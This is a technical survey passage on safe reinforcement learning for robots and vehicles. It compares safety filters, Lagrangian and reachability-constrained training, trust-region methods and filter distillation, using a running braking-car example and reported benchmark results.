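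Filters that tolerate a small risk raise a related difficulty, because the states from which a policy can keep the risk of failure below, say, 5% may not form an invariant set. An unlucky step can lead to a state where the risk is higher.

The opposite problem arises when a certificate proves that a safe action exists but doesn't provide it. A controller can use a function of the state alone to check whether the next state is safe, but it needs a model to predict which action leads there, and it still has to search. At 6 m and 10 m/s, half of the car's acceleration range is safe, so a few random samples will probably include a safe action. At 5.5 m, only full braking is safe, and random samples from the continuous range will almost certainly miss it. A certificate from a fallback policy avoids this search because the fallback's action is always safe. A function of both state and action also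 helps, since the controller can compare actions without predicting the next state.

### What researchers call a shield

Authors disagree about whether "shield" and "safety filter" mean the same thing. The survey by Guerrier and colleagues uses both words for a component that permits an action only if it doesn't lead to a safety violation, and includes methods based on barrier functions. Oh and colleagues distinguish a shield, which comes from an abstraction, usually with finitely many states, from a safety filter, which works directly on the original states through control invariance.

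Researchers don't always follow this boundary when they use the word "shield". Model predictive shielding simulates the original system and needs no finite abstraction. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use "shield" for a filter on continuous states that learns the dynamics while it runs. It samples candidate actions from the policy, predicts where they lead, and removes those that come too close to danger given the prediction's uncertainty. Their analysis links the prediction error to the average rate of violations, so their guarantee is much weaker than that of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose shields rule out every violation that their abstraction can represent.

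The broader usage fits the mathematics better, because a winning region and the zero-sublevel set of a certificate are both control-invariant sets. GenSys represents winning regions over infinite state spaces as formulas, without a finite grid. For the braking car with its speed capped at 10 m/s, such a formula would describe the same states as the inequality d ≥ S(v). The distinction that Oh and colleagues draw still matters in practice, because a winning region cannot show that the finite abstraction behind it covers the real machine.

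## Can training alone make a policy safe at every step?

A filter must check every action for as long as the machine runs. Many researchers instead build the constraint into the training objective, so that the policy learns to choose safe actions without a filter. Several of these algorithms have proofs that training converges to a safe policy, but the proofs rely on conditions that neural-network training doesn't meet. On the harder benchmarks, the trained policies still violate the constraint, though rarely.

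### One price for every violation

Most of these algorithms use a *Lagrange multiplier*, which works like a price on violations. Let J be the policy's average total reward, C its average total cost and b the budget. The algorithm looks for the policy that minimizes

L = −J + λ(C − b)

and then adjusts the multiplier λ:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(C − b)},

where α is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget.

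Suppose the braking car always starts at 10 m/s and each collision has a cost of 1. The car starts 20.5 m from the obstacle in 99% of trips and 5.5 m away in the other 1%. From 20.5 m, it can stop in time by braking at 2.5 m/s² for 40 steps, which lowers the total reward by 40 × 2.5² = 250. From 5.5 m, it must brake fully for ten steps, which lowers the reward by 1,000. With λ = 500, each collision is penalized by 500, so the best policy stops the car from 20.5 m but lets it crash from 5.5 m. If the budget equals this policy's average cost of 0.01, λ stops rising and the crashes continue.

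If the cost budget is zero, the Lagrange multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because costs are never negative. Every violation during exploration therefore makes the policy permanently more cautious. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a common Lagrangian algorithm with a zero budget had few violations, but its reward was close to zero.

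With a positive budget, the multiplier tends to oscillate because it keeps rising until the policy's cost falls below the budget, and by then it is often too high. The policy becomes overcautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and violations return. Some algorithms dampen these swings with a feedback controller like those used to regulate temperature. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this approach adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the plain update.

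### A price for each state

With a state-wise constraint, each state x needs its own multiplier λ(x), so in a continuous state space a neural network has to approximate the multipliers. Feasible Actor-Critic, an algorithm from 2021, adjusts the network's weights w by

w ← w + α × average of F(x)∇λ_w(x),

where F is a feasibility function of the current policy, minus any tolerance, and ∇λ_w(x) describes how the output at x changes with each weight. The intention is to raise the price where F is positive and lower it where F is negative.

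Training can fail because the network that sets each state's safety penalty uses the same weights for all states. Consider a policy that coasts for one step and then brakes fully. At 10 m/s, its reachability function is 0.5 from 6 m, where it brakes too late, and −2.5 from 9 m, where it brakes in time. The penalty should rise at 6 m and fall at 9 m. If the network responds almost identically to the two states, their contributions add up to −2, and the penalty falls at both. The next policy is then penalized even less for braking too late from 6 m.

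The network can also make the opposite error and spread a high multiplier from a hazard to safe states nearby. And once a policy learns to avoid a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it. The network may then stop assigning a high multiplier there, and the policy returns to the hazard. These effects add to the oscillation that occurs even with a single multiplier.

### Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning

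Yu and colleagues combined state-wise multipliers with the reachability function in 2022. Their algorithm searches for

min over π, max over λ: average of −V(x) + λ(x)F(x),

where V(x) is the total reward that policy π collects from starting state x, and F is its reachability function. From a lost state, F is positive under every policy, so λ(x) would grow forever. The algorithm caps it at a large value, at which the policy ignores reward and only tries to make the worst violation smaller.

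Each round updates four networks at different speeds. The estimates of V and F change fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest of all. The estimate of F moves towards

(1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), F(x′)}.

Yu and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal solution. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, sufficiently smooth function approximators, and at least one policy that keeps the system safe from every starting state where that is possible. The learning rates must shrink so that each has an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and the slower rates must become negligible relative to the faster ones. If the starting states cover the maximal safe set, any policy that satisfies the constraints stays safe from every state in that set.

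The discount this proof needs also shifts the boundary. With γ = 0.99 and full braking, a car at 10 m/s that starts between 5.29 m and 5.5 m from the obstacle crashes, yet its discounted F is negative. This happens because the term (1 − γ)h(x) lowers F for the steps on which the car is still far away. With γ = 0.9, F is about −1.3 even at 5 m. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, but any smaller γ classifies some unsafe states as safe.

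In the 2022 experiments, the learned safe set closely matched a numerical solution for a system with two state variables. At the end of training, a simulated quadrotor followed a circle without leaving its height limits. A policy trained with a barrier constraint was also safe, but it mostly flew horizontally and tracked the circle poorly. On three Safety Gym navigation tasks, where the agent saw only sensor readings, the method had the lowest violation rates of the methods tested.

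### Estimating the probability of a violation

A year later, Ganai and colleagues identified several weaknesses in this approach. It applies only to deterministic systems and policies. It also measures only the worst violation, which gives the learner little information. If a drone is certain to rise a metre above its height limit, a policy that then hovers 0.9 m above the limit forever has the same reachability value as one that comes straight back down.

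Their algorithm learns p(x), the probability of at least one future violation, by moving its estimate towards 1 if x violates the constraint and towards γp(x′) otherwise. It replaces the reachability function with F, the discounted sum of future violations, and searches for

min over π, max over λ: average of (1 − p)(−V + λF) + pF.

The policy mainly seeks reward under the constraint where a violation is unlikely, and mainly reduces the damage where one is almost certain. A single multiplier rises in proportion to (1 − p)F, where p is the probability of a violation. The multiplier still can't fall, because F is never negative, but the factor 1 − p stops states where a violation is almost certain from driving it up.

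The convergence theorem is similar to the one from 2022. It guarantees convergence to a locally optimal policy with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions, the function approximators are smooth, some policy has zero cost wherever that is possible, and the four learning rates follow separate schedules. Ganai and colleagues also prove that, in a deterministic system with γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to the safe set whenever any policy can.

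In a random environment, even the safest policy may have a 2% chance of violating the constraint from some state. The objective gives the reward-seeking part a weight of 0.98 in that state. This weight determines how much safety counts during training but does not cap the trained policy's risk.

In the 2023 experiments, the newer algorithm had no violations on the HalfCheetah running task and earned the most reward of the safety methods. It still had some violations on PointButton, a harder task where a robot must press buttons among moving obstacles. The method by Yu and colleagues earned slightly more reward there but had over three times as many violations, so its advantage from 2022 did not extend to this task.

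### Stabilizing the multiplier network

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* returned to state-wise multipliers in May 2026 and changed how the network learns. The policy now minimizes

−J + average of λ(x)G(x) + (ρ/2)G(x)², with G(x) = max{F(x), −λ(x)/ρ}.

The squared term penalizes a violation immediately, before the multiplier has had time to rise. After each policy update, the algorithm computes a target for every sampled state,

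λ_target(x) = max{λ(x) + ρF(x), 0},

and trains the network to match it. If violations remain large, the algorithm raises ρ by 1%, up to a limit of 5.

For the late-braking policy with λ = 1 at both states and ρ = 1, the targets are 1.5 at 6 m and 0 at 9 m. The state at 9 m can lower the multiplier only to zero, however large its safety margin is. Under the old update, its influence grew with that margin.

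The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the resulting policies is globally optimal. This result is stronger than the local results from 2022 and 2023 but needs stronger assumptions. The networks must represent the functions exactly, the algorithm must solve each policy update exactly, and J must be concave and F(x) convex in the policy. Convexity would mean that the F value of a blend of two policies is never higher than the same blend of their F values.

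The braking car violates the convexity assumption. If F is the cost value function, as in the paper's experiments, and γ = 0.9, then starting 5.5 m away at 10 m/s, F is 0 under full braking and about 5.3 if the car coasts. A policy 1% of the way from full braking to coasting brakes at 9.9 m/s². Convexity would limit its F to about 0.05, but the car stops just past the face of the obstacle, and F is about 3.5. The paper's stated reason for assuming convexity is that the standard way of obtaining it for average-cost problems is hard to extend to state-wise constraints.

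The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with five training runs of four million steps. They used a relaxed constraint, F ≤ 0.1 instead of F ≤ 0, to prevent excessive caution. The tolerance helps because the cost value function is never negative, so without it the update could never lower a multiplier. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the relaxed constraint allows a violation that is certain to occur 230 steps ahead.

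The new algorithm had the best overall balance of reward and cost, and it oscillated less than the older multiplier network. The comparison included seven other algorithms but neither of the reachability methods from 2022 and 2023. It also measured only average cost per episode.

### Small steps within a limit

Trust-region methods limit how far the policy may move in one update. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* applies this idea to the largest cost in each episode. Each update solves

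maximize the estimated gain in reward

subject to (expected largest cost) + (allowance for estimation error) ≤ w

and distance from the old policy ≤ δ.

The allowance is necessary because the algorithm predicts the new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. If each update has a solution and the algorithm finds it exactly, the expected largest cost stays within w after every update. In practice, algorithms of this type solve an approximation of the problem.

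Early in training, there may be no policy near the current one that keeps the constraint cost within its limit. Yang and colleagues point out in their paper on feasible policy iteration that methods restricted to nearby policies then typically reduce only this cost until it is back within the limit, which slows learning and makes the policy overcautious.

The guarantee also holds only in expectation. A 2024 successor, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, adds the variability of the largest cost to the quantity it limits, to obtain a high-probability guarantee. The largest cost can be k or more standard deviations above its mean in at most a fraction 1/(1 + k²) of episodes, which is 5% for k = 4.36.

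The car that ends half a metre past the face of the obstacle in 5% of trips has a largest violation with a mean of 2.5 cm and a standard deviation of about 10.9 cm. It meets a 10 cm limit on the mean but fails a 10 cm limit on the mean plus 4.36 standard deviations, which for this car is 50 cm. Any policy that meets the stricter limit exceeds 10 cm in at most 5% of episodes, which is a chance constraint and still allows collisions.

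### Does the safe region only grow?

Feasible policy iteration avoids multipliers. It treats states inside and outside the current policy's safe region differently, and each round has three parts:

1. Compute the total reward V from each state under the current policy.
2. Compute its feasibility function F, which identifies the region X from which it stays safe.
3. Inside X, choose the action with the highest long-term reward among those that keep the next state in X. Outside X, choose the action that minimizes F.

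Suppose the car can coast, brake at 5 m/s² or brake at 10 m/s², and the current policy always brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, this policy's region begins at 10.5 m, so the state at 8 m is outside it. With the constraint decay function, the update chooses the action that delays the collision longest, which is full braking. After three steps of full braking, the car is 5.3 m away and moving at 7 m/s. The old policy would need 5.25 m to stop, so the car is now inside the old region, and one update has made the state at 8 m safe.

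The region can't shrink, because from any state in X the new policy stays in X, where every state satisfies the constraint. Yang and colleagues also prove that after k rounds, the largest gap between F and the best possible F is at most γᵏ times its initial size. When F is the constraint decay function, the policy after k rounds therefore goes at least k steps before its first violation from any state in the maximal safe set. The reward converges at the same rate to the best value achievable within the initial region. The same argument applies starting from any later round, so the region that limits the reward can keep growing.

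These theorems require finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and exact updates. A small error in F invalidates the argument. For example, if the computed region wrongly includes the state at 5.2 m and 10 m/s, the update may choose to coast at 6.2 m because the next state counts as safe. The car then crashes, although braking from 6.2 m would have stopped it in time. The update has shrunk the true region, but the computed region does not show this.

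The neural-network version counts a state as safe if F is below 0.1. Yang and colleagues defend this threshold for systems in which avoiding a violation for some finite number of steps is enough to avoid it forever. Inside the region, they add a term to the objective that grows without limit as F approaches the threshold. They argue that this keeps intermediate policies feasible and lets the region keep growing, but the argument depends on F being accurate.

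The experiments covered four control tasks, with a grid of starting states from which it was possible to stay safe. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, averaged over three training runs. Constrained Policy Optimization is a trust-region method, and SAC-Lagrangian uses a single Lagrange multiplier.

| Algorithm | Following a car | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
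| Constrained Policy Optimization | 4.17% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.89% |
| Feasible policy iteration | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On four Safety Gym navigation tasks, feasible policy iteration achieved only "near-zero" violations. In the later May 2026 comparison, it was among the algorithms that became too cautious on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks and lost reward.

### Training ends before the limit

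Many of these proofs describe what happens after infinitely many updates. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real training runs cannot meet their learning-rate conditions because they have a limited number of steps. They approximate these conditions by keeping the multiplier's learning rate below the policy's. They also acknowledge that their states are continuous rather than finite, and that the smoothness of neural networks remains an open problem. Until a Lagrangian method converges, its theorem does not establish how safe the current policy is.

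The training data also determine where the constraint has any effect. Algorithms with a multiplier for each state still average their updates over sampled states, so a state that makes up a millionth of the samples has about a millionth of the influence. If the car always started more than 20 m from the obstacle during training and learned to slow down early, it would never be 8 m away at 10 m/s. Its behaviour there would depend on how the network extrapolates.

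*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* addresses this concern with maps of the learned multipliers, which look physically sensible even at speeds that were rare in training. The maps are encouraging evidence of generalization, but they cover a few slices of two tasks, and a reasonable multiplier at a state doesn't prove that the policy acts safely there.

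A learner without a model also needs examples of violations in its data. If there are none, the cost value function that equals zero everywhere fits the data perfectly and classifies every state as safe. Yu and colleagues report that their method causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set, and they say they are working on model-based alternatives. Ganai and colleagues leave preventing violations during training to future work.

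### Learning from violations that never happened

Offline methods learn only from recorded data, so they cause no new violations during training. But recordings from dangerous machines may contain few failures, since operators step in before anything breaks. If a test driver takes over at 10 m/s, 5 m from the obstacle, and the recording ends there, the last state looks safe even though a collision is already unavoidable.

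*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a method that assumes the recordings contain no violations, apart from an optional separate set of at most 100 unsafe transitions. A large language model turns a written description of the constraint into a cost function that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe. The function must classify every known unsafe example as unsafe and flag a reasonable share of the safe data. If it fails either test, the language model receives feedback and generates a new function.

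The method also trains several models of the dynamics on the recorded data. It simulates the policy from recorded states, adds noise to the actions, and keeps the simulated trajectories that reach an unsafe state. For these, it learns the feasibility function Q of a state and action by moving its estimate towards

(1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), the highest F(x′) that any of the models predicts}.

Here F is the lowest value of Q over the available actions. The data don't include every action, so the method estimates this minimum with a regression that gives low observed values more weight. An existing offline algorithm can then use the result to train the policy.

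Xue and colleagues prove that, with γ close enough to 1, the learned function is positive at every lost state. They assume that every lost state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, whatever the actions, and that at least one of the models is correct for each state and action. The braking car meets the first condition, with a limit of ten steps, if its speed never exceeds 10 m/s. They acknowledge that the second condition is much harder to guarantee, so they prove a weaker result for inaccurate models, whose error term grows with the number of predicted steps.

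The cautious cost function shortens these predictions. From 5 m at 10 m/s, the models must predict eight steps of full braking before the car hits the obstacle. If the cost function marks every state within 1 m of the obstacle as unsafe, five steps are enough. But the learner then also treats a car that could stop half a metre from the obstacle as unable to stay safe.

Xue and colleagues report that adding their method to existing offline algorithms improved safety performance by over 400% on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with only safe training data. The gain is relative to algorithms that had almost no information about danger, and it doesn't show how often the improved policies still violate the constraint.

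## What does training under a safety filter do to the policy, and can the filter be removed afterwards?

Constrained training lets a policy violate the constraint until it has learned not to. A safety filter in the training loop can prevent these violations, but it also changes the experience the policy learns from. If the braking car's policy proposes to coast at 6 m and 10 m/s, the filter brakes, the car stops in time, and the learning algorithm records a good outcome for a dangerous proposal.

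While the filter stays on, its constant corrections may reduce such a policy's reward. If an engineer later removes the filter, the car coasts into the obstacle.

### Unsafe proposals without consequences

Suppose the filter applies the smallest sufficient braking. At 6 m and 10 m/s, every proposal from coasting up to braking at 5 m/s² leads to the same executed action, next state and reward, so training gives no basis for ranking them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, call this *action aliasing*.

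Aliased proposals can persist to the end of training. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a simple simulated robot under a filter on six navigation tasks, with no incentive to avoid interventions. At the end of training, the filter was still intervening on 18% to 35% of steps. Oh and colleagues point to earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept triggering it, which made the system chatter and perform worse.

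### Filter in the environment or filter in the policy

A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment. The learner then stores its own proposal u with the reward and next state that followed, as if the car had brakes that come on by themselves near obstacles. Any standard algorithm works without modification, and its gradients are correct for this modified car even when the filter replaces the proposed action. Coasting at 6 m gets a high value estimate, which is accurate as long as the filter stays in place.

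Alternatively, the designer can treat the filter φ as part of the policy. The policy's action is then the executed one, φ(x, u), and the learner computes gradients through φ. This requires a filter with a usable derivative, and it doesn't remove the aliasing. At 6 m, φ returns 5 m/s² of braking for every gentler proposal, so its derivative with respect to u is zero for those proposals and the learner again gets no signal.

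When an action has several variables, a filter that projects onto a single linear constraint cancels the part of the gradient perpendicular to the constraint's boundary. The policy can still learn to move its proposed action along the boundary, but not back across it. Designers therefore often penalize the filter's interventions during training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) combines a differentiable filter with such a penalty for a simulated four-legged robot. A neural network, the safety critic, estimates the probability that the robot will avoid failures such as falls for the next H steps. The filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies a barrier-like condition on this estimate. It computes the corrected action directly from a formula instead of solving an optimization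 problem at every step. An "anticipation loss" trains the policy to need fewer corrections.

Ju and colleagues report that the same learning algorithm succeeded more often under action noise and pushes with their filter than with a one-step neural barrier filter or with randomized training conditions alone. Longer horizons caught more delayed failures, but they made the critic harder to train and sometimes overcautious. The filter stays on after training. It can't prevent all failures during training, because the critic learns from recorded failures and predicts only H steps ahead.

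### The safety-performance separation theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter in the environment need not cost any performance in the long run. They define a *filtered Markov decision process*, which has the original dynamics P and reward r but passes every proposal through the filter:

P_φ(x′ | x, u) = P(x′ | x, φ(x, u))

r_φ(x, u) = r(x, φ(x, u))

The filter is the perfect one described earlier, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the maximal safe set. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, that every training episode starts in the maximal safe set, that the dynamics and reward stay the same over time, and that the reward is bounded. It makes three claims:

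1. Whatever policies the algorithm tries during training, the system never leaves the maximal safe set.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with discounted, bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible expected reward in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

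The first claim follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered process is itself a Markov decision process, so existing convergence proofs apply if their conditions on learning rates and exploration still hold.

The third claim relies on the equation for the best achievable reward V from each state:

V(x) = max over all proposals u of [r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ × average of V(x′)].

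The perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe one, so searching over all proposals is the same as searching over all safe actions. For the car at 6 m and 10 m/s, proposals range from coasting to full braking, and the filter maps them to braking of 5 to 10 m/s², which is exactly the safe range. The equation is therefore the same as the one for the best safe policy. Because γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so both problems have the same best value.

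Action aliasing, where many proposals lead to the same executed action, does no harm in this setting because some proposal always produces the best safe action. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly an algorithm finds it, and adding a filter doesn't bring neural networks any closer to meeting the convergence conditions.

### Why a smaller safe set voids the optimality claim

If the filter enforces a smaller set, it never outputs some safe actions. The search over proposals therefore excludes them, and the two equations can have different solutions.

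Suppose the reward favours reaching the obstacle as early as possible without passing it, and the car starts 10.5 m away at 10 m/s. Under the perfect filter, the best policy coasts for five steps and then brakes fully, which takes 1.5 s. Now suppose the filter's fallback brakes at only 5 m/s². This fallback needs exactly 10.5 m to stop, so the filter requires braking of at least 5 m/s² from the first step. The trip takes 2 s, and further training can't shorten it.

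The first two claims hold for any valid filter. The third holds in a weaker form. If the filter allows every action that keeps the car in the smaller set, training can approach the best policy that stays inside that set.

A smaller set doesn't always reduce reward. With the original reward −a² and no discounting, the highest-reward stop from 10.5 m brakes at more than 6 m/s² at first and then eases off. This trajectory never leaves the smaller set, so the weaker fallback doesn't reduce the reward. Whether a conservative filter hurts therefore depends on the task, and the theorem no longer determines it.

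### Training under imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with the benchmark's Car robot, which has two driven wheels. In Goal, the car drives to a fixed point inside a walled square with four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. The car observes 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute the maximal safe set exactly, so the researchers trained a neural fallback policy and a neural safety value function instead.

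Two filters were built from these networks. The value-based filter uses the learned function's estimate of safety. The rollout-based filter simulates the fallback for up to 100 steps and accepts an action only if the car comes almost to a halt without a violation. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits average cost, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose only safety measure was to end an episode after a violation.

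Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had fewer violations than either baseline, but still had some because its network makes errors.

On Goal, the two filtered methods and SAC reached similar rewards, and Constrained Policy Optimization matched them only after much longer training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached the highest reward. Unfiltered policies often hit the wall when driving fast along the circle, so the filter avoided many wasted attempts.

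These results show that imperfect filters can match common baselines, but don't directly test the optimality claim. The rollout-based filter certifies only the states its learned fallback can handle, so it may not cover the maximal safe set, and nobody knows the best safe reward on these tasks.

The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy was trained separately for two million steps, 20 times the task policy's budget on Goal. An engineer can reuse the fallback policy for other tasks in the same environment, but if it is trained on a real machine, the violations during that training count too.

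### What happens when the filter comes off

Engineers have practical reasons to remove a filter even if it does not reduce reward. For 20 robots, the joint quadratic program used by Gadipudi and colleagues takes 16.9 ms, a third of the time available between control steps. It also needs the position and proposed action of every robot. Their learned policy takes 0.6 ms per robot and needs no communication. Sun and colleagues consider cases where an accurate simulator is available during training but requires too much computation to run afterwards.

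In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how removing the filter affected a point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They compared training with a barrier-function filter, with a barrier-based reward, and with both. The reward subtracts the amount by which a proposed action violates the barrier condition, plus up to 1 more depending on how far the filter moves the action. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot succeeded.

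| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy trained with no safety measure, which had experienced collisions during training.

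The barrier reward accounts for nearly all the success after the filter is removed. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 trials. But the filter kept training free of violations and sped up learning. The combination had a clearer advantage when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, succeeding in 91.7% of trials against 87.6% for the reward alone.

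Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with both components. Without a filter, it avoided obstacles when its commands would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. These demonstrations show the approach works on real hardware but don't provide a failure rate.

A barrier-based reward is not always enough. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) penalized a wheeled robot for deviating from the barrier filter's action near an obstacle, but never replaced its actions. Over ten random seeds, the robot learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The point robot's results may have been the opposite because it earned reward for every bit of progress, whereas the wheeled robot received a goal reward only on arrival and collisions didn't end its episode.

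The same experiments confirmed that training with a filter alone is dangerous. The robot reached its goal with the filter on but drove through the obstacle when the filter was off. Its value network assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal.

Guerrier and colleagues had more success with a filter that faded out during training. Near the obstacle, the robot executed a weighted average of the filter's action and the policy's action, and the filter's weight fell to zero by the end of training. The policy first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle, and it could still do both without the filter. However, an average of a safe and an unsafe action can be unsafe, so this method can't guarantee that training is free of violations.

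### Charging the policy for imagined violations

Sun and colleagues keep the filter on throughout training but charge the policy for what would have happened without it. Let F be a certificate, f the dynamics, u the proposal and u_safe the filter's replacement. The *imaginary cost* is

F(f(x, u)) − F(f(x, u_safe)).

For the braking car with F(x) = −d + S(v), coasting from d = 6 m and v = 10 m/s would lead to F = 0.5, while the filter's braking leads to F = 0. The imaginary cost is 0.5, the half metre by which the car would overshoot.

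The size of the filter's correction is a cruder measure of how serious a mistake is than the imaginary cost. At 0.4 m and 2 m/s, the filter also changes coasting to braking at 5 m/s², but the imaginary cost is 0.1 because the car would overshoot by only 10 cm. A penalty on the correction alone would treat both mistakes as equally serious. In a comparison on one task, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the correction.

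The S-3PO algorithm uses the trust-region method from *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* to limit the expected largest imaginary cost in an episode to zero. If a run from a safe state has no imaginary cost at any step, the filter never intervened, so the unfiltered policy provably produces the same run and stays safe.

The proof covers only runs in which the filter never intervenes. If an unfiltered policy makes one unsafe choice, its trajectory separates from the filtered one, and it may enter states that were missing from its training. Because the imaginary cost is never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero would rule this out for almost every run from the training distribution, but in practice training stops at a small estimated value. Sun and colleagues leave the probabilistic version of the proof to future work.

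The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training for five of the nine tasks, over two random seeds. In the hazard tasks, the cost measures how far the robot intrudes into a forbidden circle. In the pillar task, it is the number of steps during which the robot touches a pillar.

| Task | Filter-only training, filter on | Filter-only training, filter off | S-3PO, filter on | S-3PO, filter off |
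|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 4 hazards | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.015 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.171 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0.071 | 0.691 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Four-legged robot, 1 hazard | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-legged robot, 1 hazard | 0.206 | 0.354 | 0.267 | 0.344 |

S-3PO usually reduced the safety cost after the filter was removed, sometimes to zero, but on the task with eight hazards it did worse than training with the filter alone. On the six point-robot tasks, it also cut filter interventions to between 0.6% and 3.4% of steps. The improvement can come with lower reward. With eight pillars, S-3PO earned a reward of 2.03 per episode without the filter, compared with 2.62 for filter-only training.

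The table also shows violations with the filter on, so for the two-legged robot S-3PO didn't achieve its stated aim of training without violations. The filter's proof assumes that the robot can produce any acceleration within its limits and that only one obstacle is critical at a time. Legged robots and crowded scenes may not satisfy these assumptions.

### Distilling the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues trace failures after the filter is removed to two gaps in the training data. Data collected under the filter contain no bad outcomes for unsafe actions the policy proposes, and few states close to a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues address each gap separately, in a simulation where several robots must cross a shared space.

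One way to handle aliased proposals is to store the executed safe actions and train with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which evaluates only actions present in the data. The learner then never estimates the value of a proposal that the filter replaced. SAC trains the policy toward the actions with the highest estimated value, and these may be safe only because of the filter.

The computer generates the dangerous states missing from the recorded data. At each update, it creates states in which robots are close to obstacles, walls or one another and moving towards a collision. It adds these to recorded states and randomly shifted copies of them. The filter calculates a safe action for each state, and the policy learns to imitate it. This is *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. No robot has to enter the dangerous states, so training stays free of collisions.

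The table gives the share of 300 test episodes that had a collision after the filter was removed. All the policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles, and none collided during training with the filter on. The last column gives results for the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training under the filter | Collisions without it, 3 robots | Collisions without it, 16 robots |
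|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions removes most of the collisions in the training setting, but distillation makes the policy safer outside it. Imitation alone gave the fewest collisions with 16 robots, though fewer robots reached their goals (92.6%, against 99.6% for IQL with distillation). Giving more weight to reward raised the share of goals reached in the training setting from 93.4% to 97.9%, but also raised collisions with 16 robots from 7% to 36%.

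When the robots sensed only their surroundings, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 300 in each of six settings with up to three robots. A policy that collides in 1% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a collision. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

Gadipudi and colleagues also tested the barrier reward from *CBF-RL*. It worked well for a single robot, but three robots that controlled their acceleration collided in 23% to 67% of episodes. The team used a different learning algorithm from the original work, so this is not a direct replication. They suggest that the reward discourages a robot from approaching any obstacle, even though every route through a crowd passes close to one.

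### The guarantee that remains

A valid filter keeps the system safe whatever action the policy proposes. Without the filter, any safety guarantee applies to one particular network and must cover every state that network reaches.

Gadipudi and colleagues derive such a guarantee for robots that control their velocity directly. Let B be a barrier function that is zero or negative when a robot keeps its safety margin. Let ν be the amount by which the unfiltered action violates the barrier condition, and Δt the time step. Then

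B(next state) ≤ (1 − αΔt)B(x) + νΔt,

where α sets how quickly the barrier condition pushes B back down. If ν never exceeds a bound ν_max, a robot that starts within its margin never exceeds it by more than ν_max/α. Small errors therefore don't build up over time. In their simulation, α is 3 per second and the margin around obstacles is 7.5 cm. A robot can hit an obstacle only if, at some step, it approaches at least 0.225 m/s faster than the barrier condition allows.

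Training doesn't establish a bound on ν at every state. It reduces the average error on the artificial and recorded states. To draw conclusions about deployment, the theory needs a *coverage factor* C, which limits how much more often the deployed robots visit any group of states than training sampled it. The probability of hitting a given obstacle at any one step is then at most

C × (average of ν²) / (α × margin)².

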